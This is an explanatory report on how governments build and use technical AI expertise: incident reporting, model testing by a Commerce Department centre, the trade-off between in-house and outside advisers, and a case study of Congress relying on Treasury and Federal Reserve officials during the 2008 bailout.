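# AI expertise inside government: how officials judge AI developments and whom they rely on in a crisis

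## What does a government need in order to judge an AI development for itself?

AI expertise inside government is the technical knowledge of AI that a public body has on its own staff or can call in quickly. The body may need this knowledge to decide whether to let a company release a new model, warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, or take no action. The people with the legal power to decide (ministers, legislators, agency heads, a president) are rarely AI specialists, so they rely on someone else's account of what the technology can do. If they usually ask whoever already works nearby, hiring decisions from years earlier can shape what a government does in an emergency.

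Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of Pentagon research, so the state had its own experts in both. Companies, however, built modern AI. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) call AI risk "a public problem in private hands". They put private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, and the private share of the country's AI computing capacity at almost 94 per cent. So the people who best understand a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) mostly work for the firm that sells it. But the firm also lacks some relevant knowledge, such as the state secrets needed to judge how much a model's answers on nuclear weapons matter. Since early 2024, the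 developer Anthropic has worked on that question with the federal agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile.

### From event to decision

Between an AI development and a government's response to it lie six steps.

1. Learning that something has happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, separates two channels. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. Both can fail for dull reasons. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined a company losing control of a model while its own worried employees had no idea whom in government to contact. They proposed regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained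 people on it, and resident inspectors of the kind that nuclear plants have.

2. Getting access to the model or the data. Without it, as *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) puts it, oversight belongs to "the realm of theory". American access is voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026) reported in May that those three companies, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, now let a Commerce Department centre test models before release. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models*, which lets testers see what a model can do and not merely what it will agree to do. Goodwill has limits, though: Egan and colleagues cite a report that one developer received legal advice against joining government tests on chemical,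 biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation.

3. Testing. The same centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The quality of such work varies a good deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on the attackers' skill. Benchmarks have a different problem: the questions may have leaked into the training data, in which case a high score partly measures memory.

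4. Interpreting the result. A correct test can still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for treating a sound finding about one part as a finding about the whole. An evaluator may clear a company's flagship product while a riskier internal model runs with wider permissions, or the company may add a tool or loosen a filter after the test, so that the same model now behaves differently. Anyone who did not run the test also has to know what it measured. When the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics.

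5. Getting the finding to the person who decides. Egan and colleagues recall the inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, which concluded that the government already held the intelligence it needed to anticipate them, scattered across agencies. The American route for AI findings is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report in November that officials at the Commerce centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST does list recent guidance from the centre on incident readiness, so the silence is not total, but in August Congress was asking why its reports on particular AI systems had stopped.

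6. Deciding. This takes legal power and an option that someone has worked out beforehand. A federal rule typically needs two to three years. Emergency routes are much faster: in 2024 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave civilian agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable piece of networking software.

Suppose a country has an excellent testing institute. On Monday its staff correctly find that a model due out on Friday can take over the control software of water plants, and they grade the finding "level 3" on their own scale. They send the report to the science ministry, which funds the institute. But the environment minister has power over water plants, and the minister's staff are not on the distribution list and would not know what level 3 meant. On Thursday the minister hears a rumour and calls the company, which is confident in its safeguards. The company releases the model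 on Friday. More testers would not have changed the outcome, but one person in the environment ministry who knew the scale and had the institute's phone number might have.

International comparisons can miss this sort of failure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public information to assess countries on six indicators, including technical evaluation and a combined measure of monitoring, early warning and response. For example, it checks for a national AI safety institute in the government documents that established one, so the invented country would get full credit for its institute.

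### Advice, deference and delegation

An in-house expert is a specialist whom the body making the decision employs or has on loan from another employer. The institute's testers work for the state, but the environment minister has no in-house expert.

Deference means adopting an expert's judgement without being able to check its substance. The minister on the telephone defers to the company. A minister with a specialist on staff would probably defer to the specialist instead, and would be no better able to check the advice. In both cases the minister keeps the legal power to decide and can change course the next morning.

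Delegation gives that legal power to someone else. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a case where a legislature declined to delegate. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. An agency with power over the definition of a covered model could have revised it fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed a new bill. But delegation reduces accountability, since voters cannot remove an agency's staff.

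Advisory capacity is the people, access and channels that bring technical knowledge to a decision-maker in time to be used. Surge capacity is the narrower ability to bring outside specialists into government service within days or weeks of an emergency. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts, and Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) suggests "emergency teams" ready for secondment. Either would supply people but not the channels, so a reservist arriving mid-crisis would still need a security clearance and an official willing to listen.

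### Where the knowledge comes from

Permanent staff know how their agency works, can hold security clearances and will still be there next year. But their knowledge of AI is hard to keep current, because the field changes quickly and developers pay far more than government does. Even a specialist who left an AI laboratory three years ago may have outdated knowledge.

Secondees and fellows come from universities, companies or foundations for a year or two. They bring fresh knowledge but take it with them when they leave, and a secondee who expects to return to a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

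Advisory committees let a government draw on several points of view at once and on eminent people who would never take a civil service job, but they are slow. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through a law for fiscal year 2019, produced a report of almost 800 pages, which is useful for legislation but not for an official who needs an answer the same day. In autumn 2026 President Trump commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers, which is also an advisory committee.

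Companies and contractors have the deepest knowledge of AI systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one result of working with them, a test called DualChem from the data company Scale, which is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But a supplier may gain from the answer, so the government needs staff of its own who can understand what the supplier delivers. Forethought warns that a government without experienced staff, or the means to compare alternatives, becomes more vulnerable to private influence. Egan and colleagues see a partial solution in the 44 federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government. These centres have access to sensitive government data that ordinary contractors lack, and they keep some technical independence. Even so, the CNAS report treats them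 as a complement to internal staff, partly because so much of the relevant material is classified.

### Who does what in Washington

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy on them across agencies.
- The National Security Council brings defence, intelligence and foreign-policy officials together to prepare the president's decisions.
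- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on AI from October 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), the director of national intelligence heads it, with three other senior officials, and its leaders report to the president and the chief of staff.
- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, sets interest rates, supervises banks and lends to the financial system in a panic.
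- The Pentagon buys and uses AI for military purposes, and has a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to speed that up.
- CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre behind the tests described above, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out. It was formerly CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute.
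- Congress makes law, grants money and questions the executive. The Congressional Research Service briefs its members, the Government Accountability Office audits agencies and assesses technologies, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates costs. Until it lost its funding in 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also gave Congress technical studies.

None of these bodies covers all six steps. CAISSI can test, but it cannot order a company to hold back a model.

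### Building capacity before knowing the rules

Nobody yet knows which rules advanced AI will need. The CNAS report and *Radical Optionality* both argue that a government can delay making those rules but should start preparing now.

Egan and colleagues divide the preparation into three capacities. Situational awareness is the ability to detect, analyse and understand new AI capabilities and risks, which covers most of the chain up to interpretation. Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a finding makes that necessary. Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when something goes wrong, and to learn from it. Each capacity supports the others. For example, officials who learn of a capability early can see which policies need revising, and they can use the lessons of an incident to find what their monitoring missed.

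Their main argument is that AI advances quickly. In the 180 days between an executive order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan it commissioned, the length of software task that AI models could complete nearly tripled. Plans also go out of date; the national plan for responding to cyber incidents went eight years without substantive revision. So the report recommends a standing group under the science office and the National Security Council, playbooks that list in advance the legal powers available for each kind of risk, quarterly reports to Congress, and regular exercises with companies. It also recommends that the government work out now how to make testing compulsory, in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Progress on some of this has been slow. The Action Plan called for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, but ten months later Raunak and Cihon (2026), two officials who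 presented *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop, were still "sketching the problem space".

Winter and Bullock reach a similar conclusion from more general premises. They assume that AI might bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years; that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain; that its military uses mean it will need some government oversight; and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. They do not try to prove the first assumption. The fourth matters most for staffing, because if a government could assemble competent testers, secure facilities and lawful powers in a few weeks, waiting would do little harm. Surge capacity is therefore a point of dispute, since the case for a large permanent staff is weaker the better surge capacity works.

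The budget is the "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal. They would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation and hire more top specialists than current rules require. They argue that a measure would be worth its price even with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. Spending that has a one-in-twenty chance of helping pays when the benefit is more than twenty times the cost. Egan and colleagues want $59.2 million a year for the Commerce centre, so on those odds one year's funding would have to prevent a loss of about $1.2 billion, which a serious failure of critical infrastructure could plausibly exceed.

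That supports a bigger budget but not an almost unlimited one, because the test applies to each additional dollar, and the hundredth evaluator adds less than the tenth. Testing a frontier model also takes much the same skills as building one, and few people have them, so in the short run a government mostly hires them away from other work, perhaps including safety work elsewhere.

A libertarian objection is that an agency with this capacity may start to see problems that call for using it. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule out abuse. The essay's answer is oversight by elected officials and a preference for measures that give little direct power over anyone, such as hiring and testing. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock leave a large expansion of emergency powers off their list. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because an official would also cite a government tester's finding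 of danger to justify using a power that already exists.

The main drawback is committing money and staff to emergencies that may not come. Winter and Bullock accept that if AI progress stalled, most of what they propose would be redundant. Some of the investment is useful even without an emergency, since evaluators who test each new model do useful work and keep their skills current. A reserve costs less, but its members' skills are harder to maintain. They need exercises, up-to-date clearances and employers willing to release them, and a legislature has to keep funding all of this through years when nobody calls them up.

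## Why do politicians defer to in-house experts when a crisis moves fast?

Politicians in a fast-moving crisis often follow the specialists already on their staff. The usual explanation has five premises:

- The official cannot check the substance of technical advice.
- Delay is costly, because the damage grows while the official waits.
- It takes time to find an outside expert, look into that person's record and arrange access to secret material.
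- The official already knows the in-house expert, who has a security clearance and works nearby.
- Following official advice gives the official cover if things go wrong.

If all five conditions hold, the official will usually act on the in-house expert's judgement, even when there is a better expert elsewhere. So whoever the government hired before the crisis has unusual influence during it, whether or not they are good at the job.

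### What waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows when an outsider's extra skill justifies the wait. Suppose an official must decide whether to make a company withdraw an AI model. The in-house adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, an outsider is right 90 per cent of the time, and a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. Following the outsider would then reduce the average harm from 30 units to 10. But the official needs ten days to find, vet and brief the outsider, so waiting is worthwhile only if each day of delay does less than 2 units of harm. If each day does 5 units, waiting would add 50 units of harm to avoid 20, and the official should follow the in-house adviser despite the lower accuracy.

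Hiring the better adviser beforehand removes the wait. At 5 a day, that saves the full 20. At 1 a day, it saves only 10, because the official would otherwise have waited for the outsider. The early hire is therefore worth most in the fastest emergencies. Surge capacity also helps, since a reserve that supplies the outsider in two days instead of ten raises the break-even point from 2 a day to 10.

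The comparison favours the outsider by assuming that the official knows who is right 90 per cent of the time. In a real crisis many people offer advice. If half of them are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half only 50 per cent, an outsider picked at random is right 70 per cent of the time, which is no better than the in-house expert. The official can only do better by vetting the outsiders, which is slow.

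However, the example treats the decision as final. Often the official can order the withdrawal today, keep looking for the outsider, and lift the order ten days later if the outsider disagrees, in which case the in-house adviser's influence lasts ten days. Some decisions can't be reversed this way. For example, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall the copies.

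### Advisers with aims of their own

So far the adviser has wanted what the official wants. Now suppose the government did hire the 90 per cent expert, but this expert hopes to return to industry and in a quarter of cases recommends what suits the company, which is the wrong choice for the official. In the other three-quarters, the expert's advice is still right 90 per cent of the time. Overall, the expert gives the official the right advice 67.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the 70 per cent adviser who shares the official's aims.

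Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel (1987) modelled a legislature and one of its committees. The committee can put effort into studying a question and learn how a policy would turn out, while the full chamber sees only the bill that the committee proposes. If the two want the same thing, the chamber can trust the bill. The further their aims diverge, the more reason the committee has to slant its proposals. The chamber expects this and discounts them, so it learns less of what the committee knows. Gilligan and Krehbiel proved that the chamber can sometimes do better by giving up its right to amend. A committee whose bill faces only a yes-or-no vote has more reason to study the question, and its bill reveals more of what it learned. In return, the chamber accepts a policy tilted somewhat towards the committee's wishes, which is worthwhile only while their aims are fairly close.

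Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each choose how much effort to put into learning about possible projects. Some projects would be disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing will not pick one blindly. If their interests overlap enough, the boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which gives the subordinate real authority while the boss keeps formal authority. Overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates because they leave the boss less able to learn. This shift also has a benefit, because subordinates work harder to learn about projects when they expect to get their way than when the boss checks everything.

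Politicians give bureaucrats more discretion as the two groups' preferences converge, a pattern political scientists call the ally principle. Clark and Patty (2020), in *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, treat it as a core lesson of research on bureaucracy. But a crisis increases an adviser's real authority without bringing the adviser's aims closer to the official's, so the official must have judged those aims earlier, perhaps at the job interview.

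### How well the premises hold

Officials vary in how well they can check advice. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Christopher Whyte, 2023) describes two experiments on how decision-makers treat AI systems in cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped them judge how useful and credible an input was. But when they believed a human was involved in producing it, expertise helped less and they were willing to act on less information. An in-house expert who passes on an AI system's output might similarly reassure a minister, even without having examined it.

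Outsiders can act quickly in a crisis, as one did during the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017. WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment), infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to a study of crises and AI governance by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, an independent researcher bought a domain name, which stopped the spread by that evening. Nobody had to vet the researcher, because the fix did not require an official's decision. Some British hospitals, however, shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. The National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the British response although it was new, and Chatham House credits its technical credibility for the role it played. An agency can therefore build the credibility it needs in a crisis without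 having existed for decades.

An expert can be known to an official without being cleared or close by. An outsider who has briefed a minister for years, for example, is also familiar to the minister. Clearance and presence are harder to get without a government job, but a government may have a dozen cleared experts who disagree with one another. Employment makes them available, but which of them the minister hears depends on other factors, such as rank, a good relationship with the chief of staff, or a clear way of talking.

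Political cover is the least dependable of the five premises. A minister who followed official advice can say so at the inquiry, and Clark and Patty agree that a politician might use experts as a shield when the right policy is unpopular. But they add that politicians sometimes attack the experts who could protect them. Cover also depends on the public's respect for the adviser. During the Covid-19 pandemic, there were cases of blame-shifting, and some scientists' influence faded.

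The argument can hold even if deferring to in-house experts gives politicians no political cover, but it depends heavily on how long it takes to vet an outsider. If vetting took an hour, the in-house expert would have little advantage, however little the official knew and however fast the damage grew.

### Officials facing a simulated AI attack

A crisis that involves AI may make officials slower and more dependent on advice, judging by another of Whyte's experiments. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, put national security decision-makers through a simulated crisis. The VCU Wilder School, the school of government where Whyte teaches, gives the design. Almost 700 emergency-management and homeland-security professionals played through a scenario in which a foreign government interferes in an election in their country. Some faced only human hackers.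 Others faced hackers with some help from AI. A third group learned that a "strategic" AI program was orchestrating the whole attack. (The school lists participants from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia, whereas the paper's abstract mentions only the United States.)

Participants who faced human hackers generally responded as they had been trained to, whether or not the hackers used AI. Those who faced the strategic AI doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education moderated people's reactions to the AI-assisted hackers but, according to the VCU Wilder School, made no difference against the strategic AI.

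A small group of participants, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general, behaved in the opposite way. They took risks and made decisions that contradicted their training. Whyte calls this the "Great Machine" problem, in which people put so much faith in the power of one technology that they stop paying attention to what a particular system can do.

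In a later article, *Bolts from the blue*, Whyte put the AI on the officials' own side instead. The VCU Wilder School describes two large simulations in which military and policy professionals had no AI, an AI tool that supported their decisions, or an AI with authority to decide for itself. Those with the autonomous system again hesitated, were uncertain and asked for more intelligence, while those with the support tool behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis. Whyte doubts that exposure to the technology alone will solve this problem, since officials are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

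If each day of delay loses 5, as in the earlier illustration, an official who spends four days asking for more intelligence loses as much as the better adviser could have saved. Having someone on hand who can say what the AI system can and cannot do should shorten that delay, but this is an inference. The reported results concern hesitation, risk-taking and requests for information, so they do not show whether participants would have believed an in-house expert over an outsider. Hiring also carries a risk, because the in-house expert could hold the same beliefs as the reckless minority.

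### Why legislatures hand power to the executive

Legislatures in an emergency often go beyond deference and delegate to the executive. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Posner and Vermeule compared the American responses to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They reject what they call the Madisonian view, in which the executive acts only after Congress has deliberated and authorized it, or at most takes stopgap measures until Congress can meet. They prefer an account drawn from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that legislatures "come too late" to crises in a modern state.

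Politicians defer to in-house experts because legislatures are poorly placed to act both before a crisis and during one. Before a crisis, a legislature has neither the information nor the motive to prepare. Nobody can tell whom a precautionary law would help or hurt. That ought to make the law fairer, but it also means that no group of legislators has a strong reason to push it up a crowded agenda. Once the crisis has begun, the legislature has a motive but cannot manage events. It is slow because it has committees, hundreds of members and often two chambers, and each day of debate does more harm than it would in normal times.

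In a crisis, the executive usually acts first, under whatever old laws it can find. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt regulated the banks through a creative reading of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. After September 2001, George W. Bush's administration targeted al-Qaeda's money partly under a 1977 law that Congress had passed to restrict the president's power to seize property. The executive then asks Congress for broad new powers. According to Posner and Vermeule, Congress grants much of what it asks for, but not all.

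Congress can regain some leverage over the executive because bargaining power depends on which side is more impatient for a deal. The public blames a few executive officials for a disaster, whereas hundreds of legislators share the blame for a failed negotiation. The executive may therefore need a deal more urgently and make concessions to get one. Even so, Posner and Vermeule think legislators mostly make minor changes to the executive's response. In 2008, the House of Representatives' initial vote against the bank rescue delayed the new powers by only days.

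In both crises, they write, only experts could really understand the threat, and perhaps only experts with security clearances or privileged information. Those experts disagreed with one another and could not explain their views adequately even to politicians. The executive may also know things about the scale of a crisis that it cannot fully convey to Congress. When a legislature delegates under these conditions, it also gives up the choice of expert, and the advice that counts then comes from whoever works for the treasury secretary or the president.

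*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, an earlier article by Vermeule (2008), offers a useful standard for such decisions. A "rational legislature" updates its view of the risk as the evidence warrants and delegates new power accordingly. By that standard, a quick vote does not prove that legislators panicked. But if all the evidence comes from the officials who are asking for the power, members can hardly tell a real emergency from an exaggerated one.

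There are two reasons not to treat this account as a fixed rule. First, legislatures sometimes act without a crisis. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a law review article, finds that a wide range of events prompt financial laws, contrary to the common belief that crises drive most of them. It also finds that typically one "policy entrepreneur", a person who adopts a reform and gathers support for it, builds a temporary coalition. Second, Posner and Vermeule take Congress as it is and deliberately set aside proposals to improve it. Having its own technical staff would not make Congress much faster, but it could help members decide which of the three steps to refuse.

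### Ideas on the shelf

An official in a hurry needs a plan as well as an adviser, and rarely has time to write one. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to keep alternatives available until politicians needed them.

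In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics (elections and the public mood). A policy window opens when the three come together, often after a disaster, and a policy entrepreneur with a proposal ready can push it through. Most of the work on the proposal happens years earlier, when few people are interested.

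Chatham House concludes from its case studies that crises speed up existing institutions and procedures but rarely create them from scratch. The chance for reform passes as attention shifts and interest groups harden their positions. It also warns that some very large crises change little.

The journalist Ezra Klein applied this thinking to AI in a July 2023 interview on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Klein expected Congress to regulate AI after something went wrong, such as a failure of critical infrastructure or a huge online scam. When the interviewer suggested keeping ambitious proposals in a drawer for that day, Klein replied that people need "ideas on the shelf, not in your drawer", where others can reach them. The ideas also have to come from a source that policymakers trust and already have some relationship with.

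Drawing on years of reporting on Congress, Klein told 80,000 Hours that about seven people end up mattering on any given subject, and that an outsider should find out who they are and whom they listen to. Perhaps only seven people read a think tank's report, but five of them may be congressional staff working on the issue. Most people have never read *Jump-Starting America*, a book by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, but Klein understood that it had mattered a good deal to the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

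Gruber and Johnson influenced a law without holding government jobs, because their ideas were in print and staff had time to read them. A prior relationship with officials can partly substitute for having worked in government, at least where secret material is not involved. In-house experts still have an advantage in a fast crisis, because they can find the relevant published work and tell the minister which part applies.

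The relationships Klein saw in 2023 were mostly with companies. Klein described "a weird level of reliance" by policymakers on the people building AI systems, and gave the example of President Biden talking to Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. If the deference argument is right, we would expect this of officials who have no specialists of their own. Klein wanted strong national institutions that paid high salaries, and "300 excellent AI experts from different domains" somewhere in government.

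Klein said in the interview that heated and polarised issues, such as climate change and immigration, are often the hardest to legislate on, so a burst of attention may not lead to new laws. A prepared idea needs a crisis that leaves people willing to agree.

### Why governments lose experts before they need them

Clark and Patty built a formal model of why a government whose leaders value expertise might still not keep its in-house experts, even if those experts matter greatly in a disaster.

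A policy-maker divides a budget between two goods, such as environmental protection and industrial growth. The expert values both as well, but may weigh them differently. After seeing the policy, the expert resigns if it is unacceptable and otherwise stays in government. A disaster may then shrink the budget, but an expert who has stayed reduces the loss. The policy-maker can therefore sensibly either choose their ideal policy and risk losing the expert, or choose the best policy that the expert will tolerate.

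The budget is

B = 1 − δ(1 − κe)d

where d is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if not, and e is 1 if the expert stayed and 0 if not. The share of the budget that an unmitigated disaster destroys is δ, and κ is the share of that loss which the expert prevents.

In an invented example, a disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would destroy half the government's budget, but would do 60 per cent less damage with the expert present. After a disaster, the government has 0.8 of its budget left with the expert and 0.5 without. Averaged over good and bad outcomes, however, it has 0.98 with the expert and 0.95 without, so the policy-maker will give up only about 3 per cent of the value of the ideal policy to keep the expert. If the chance of disaster were 50 per cent, that figure would be about 17 per cent. A government can thus let an expert go for reasons that look sound in advance, and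 then badly need that expert when a disaster happens.

In the model, policy-makers with more extreme preferences are more likely to lose their experts and have larger expected losses from disasters. This holds in both political directions, and none of these policy-makers dislikes expertise itself. When several people with different views must agree on policy, they tend to choose a more moderate one, which helps keep experts in their jobs.

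The political scientists Clark and Patty illustrate the mechanism with the Environmental Protection Agency, where many career scientists left in 2017 after a new administrator, Scott Pruitt, changed its direction. This example does not test the model. The result about extremists also depends on how the model represents politics. Clark and Patty acknowledge that expertise would be more valuable to extremists if policy were a single left-right line and each person preferred outcomes close to their own position. The trade-off between keeping an expert and getting one's preferred policy is more plausible than the prediction about who will make the worse choice.

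A simpler reason to let experts go is the belief that they will come back. Defending cuts to the American pandemic response team, President Trump said that "we can get them back very quickly". In the earlier illustration, this means assuming a wait close to zero, which would make it wasteful to pay experts through the quiet years. Clark and Patty reply that a government cannot build knowledge and capacity rapidly. Measuring how long hiring actually takes would settle much of this disagreement.

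Their model also implies that the experts who remain tend to share the policy-maker's leanings, since those who disagreed most had the most reason to leave. A leader will find them easy to trust in an emergency, but is less likely to hear from them that the government's existing policy is part of the problem.

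## What happened when Congress relied on the Treasury and the Federal Reserve in 2008?

In September 2008, Congress had about two weeks to decide whether to give the Treasury $700 billion to stop a financial panic. Its members learned most of what they knew about the danger from Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson, Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke and their staffs. The episode is one of Posner and Vermeule's two examples of a legislature arriving late to a crisis.

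The crisis began with subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). American lenders had made large numbers of them, and banks had bundled them into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms held the losses, so lenders grew wary of all of them. Mishkin (2011), who sat on the Federal Reserve's board until August 2008, writes in *Over the Cliff* that in mid-2008 this still looked like a fairly mild disruption.

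### From Lehman's failure to the rescue law

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities, collapsed, and investors rushed to withdraw from the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. Savers and companies treat such funds almost like bank accounts, but this one's shares had fallen below their usual value of a dollar. As the panic spread to other funds, the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to pay everyday bills, stopped functioning. Phillip Swagel, then the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, recalls in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that industrial companies told the Treasury they would soon run short of cash.

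The Federal Reserve (the Fed) could save AIG without a vote in Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, a 1932 provision, let it lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances". At least five governors had to agree, and the borrower had to offer good collateral and be unable to get credit elsewhere. On September 16 the Fed lent AIG up to $85 billion under this section, in return for a stake of almost 80 per cent. Officials later said that Lehman had lacked the collateral for a similar loan. The economist Laurence Ball studied the evidence for years and concluded that Lehman had enough, but nobody in Congress could have checked that in a week. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform law after the crisis, limited section 13(3) to programmes open to many borrowers and required the treasury secretary's approval.

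Paulson and Bernanke decided that week that rescuing firms one at a time was not working, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Financial Meltdown and Policy Response* (2008), a report by Republican members of Congress. On the evening of September 18, they went to Speaker Nancy Pelosi's office with Christopher Cox, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and asked congressional leaders for new powers. The briefing lasted about 90 minutes, according to ABC News' *Dems, Republicans 'Coming Together' as Bush Team Pitches Econ Plan*. The Speaker's statement the next morning, *Pelosi on Financial Crisis* (2008), promised quick action but said Congress would examine the formal proposal. Chris Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, was a Democrat and so belonged to the party opposed to President Bush, but he soon publicly adopted the officials' alarm, warning that the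 country could be "days away from a complete meltdown of our financial system", as PBS News Hour (2008) reported.

The Treasury followed with a three-page written request on September 20. It asked for authority to hold up to $700 billion of mortgage-related assets at any one time. A Treasury spokeswoman told Forbes that the figure was not based on any particular data point.

Members were much less friendly in public. On September 23 they questioned Paulson and Bernanke for five hours, which The Washington Times (2008) called a "rude reception". The next day the two men testified at a House Financial Services Committee hearing, published as *The Future of Financial Services* (2008). Congress also heard from its own expert, Peter Orszag, who directed the Congressional Budget Office. He told another House committee on September 24 that the purchases could even cause more failures by revealing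 that some firms had overvalued their assets.

By September 25 negotiators from both parties were close to agreement on almost every issue, according to *Pelosi Remarks After White House Meeting on Crisis in Financial Markets* (2008). But on September 29 the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 7 per cent that day. The Senate passed an expanded version by 74 to 25 on October 1, and the House passed it by 263 to 171 on October 3. Bush signed it that afternoon. The programme became known as the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP).

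### What Congress changed and what it took on trust

| | Treasury's request, September 20 | Law, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $700 billion at any one time | $250 billion at once; $100 billion more if the president certified the need; the last $350 billion unless Congress voted to block it |
| Courts | No court or agency could review the secretary's decisions | Courts could overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions |
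| Oversight | A report to Congress after three months, then twice a year | An oversight board, a special inspector general and a panel chosen by Congress |
| Terms for firms | None | Limits on executive pay; rights for the government to buy shares in firms that sold it assets |

Treasury & Risk's *Follow the Money* (2009) said Paulson ended up with less power and half the money. This somewhat overstates the cut, because the second half would be released unless Congress stopped it, and in January 2009 the Senate declined to block it.

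Most of these changes concern who oversees the Treasury secretary, what taxpayers get in return and how fast the money goes out. Legislators can judge these matters without training in finance. But on technical matters, Congress mostly took the officials' word that a collapse was close, that $700 billion was about the right sum, and that buying mortgage assets was the right remedy.

The Treasury changed its plan within two weeks, announcing on October 14 that it would put $250 billion directly into banks by buying their shares. The law allowed this because its definition of a "troubled asset" included any financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed chairman, thought it necessary to buy to promote financial stability. That clause let the Treasury choose a different plan from the one members of Congress had debated. Swagel insists that Paulson meant to buy assets when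 he asked for the money, and that he switched because markets worsened.

It is harder to tell whether a collapse was close. Treasury & Risk reported that three senior economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis examined the Fed's own data in October and found that banks were still lending to companies, consumers and one another. The magazine added that the financial system had survived the delay in Congress, so perhaps it had never been in such danger. Neither point is decisive. The system had help during the delay, because the government had guaranteed money market funds and the Fed was lending heavily. Economists at the Boston Fed replied to the Minneapolis analysis that total lending can hold up in a panic even while banks refuse new loans, because companies draw on credit lines they arranged earlier. The Minneapolis analysis also came too late for a sceptical member of Congress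 to use in September.

The House's initial rejection of the bailout is the best evidence that Congress did not automatically defer to the experts. Its later approval is weaker evidence of trust in them than it might seem. Paulson and Bernanke gave much the same advice before both votes, but in between, share prices plunged and the Senate added tax breaks and raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000.

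### How the officials' backgrounds shaped the plan

Bernanke had built his academic career studying the Great Depression. In a well-known 1983 article, he argued that bank failures made the Depression worse by cutting off credit to borrowers whom only the failed banks knew well. An official who believes this will see a banking panic as a threat to jobs throughout the economy, and will probably prefer lending too much to lending too little.

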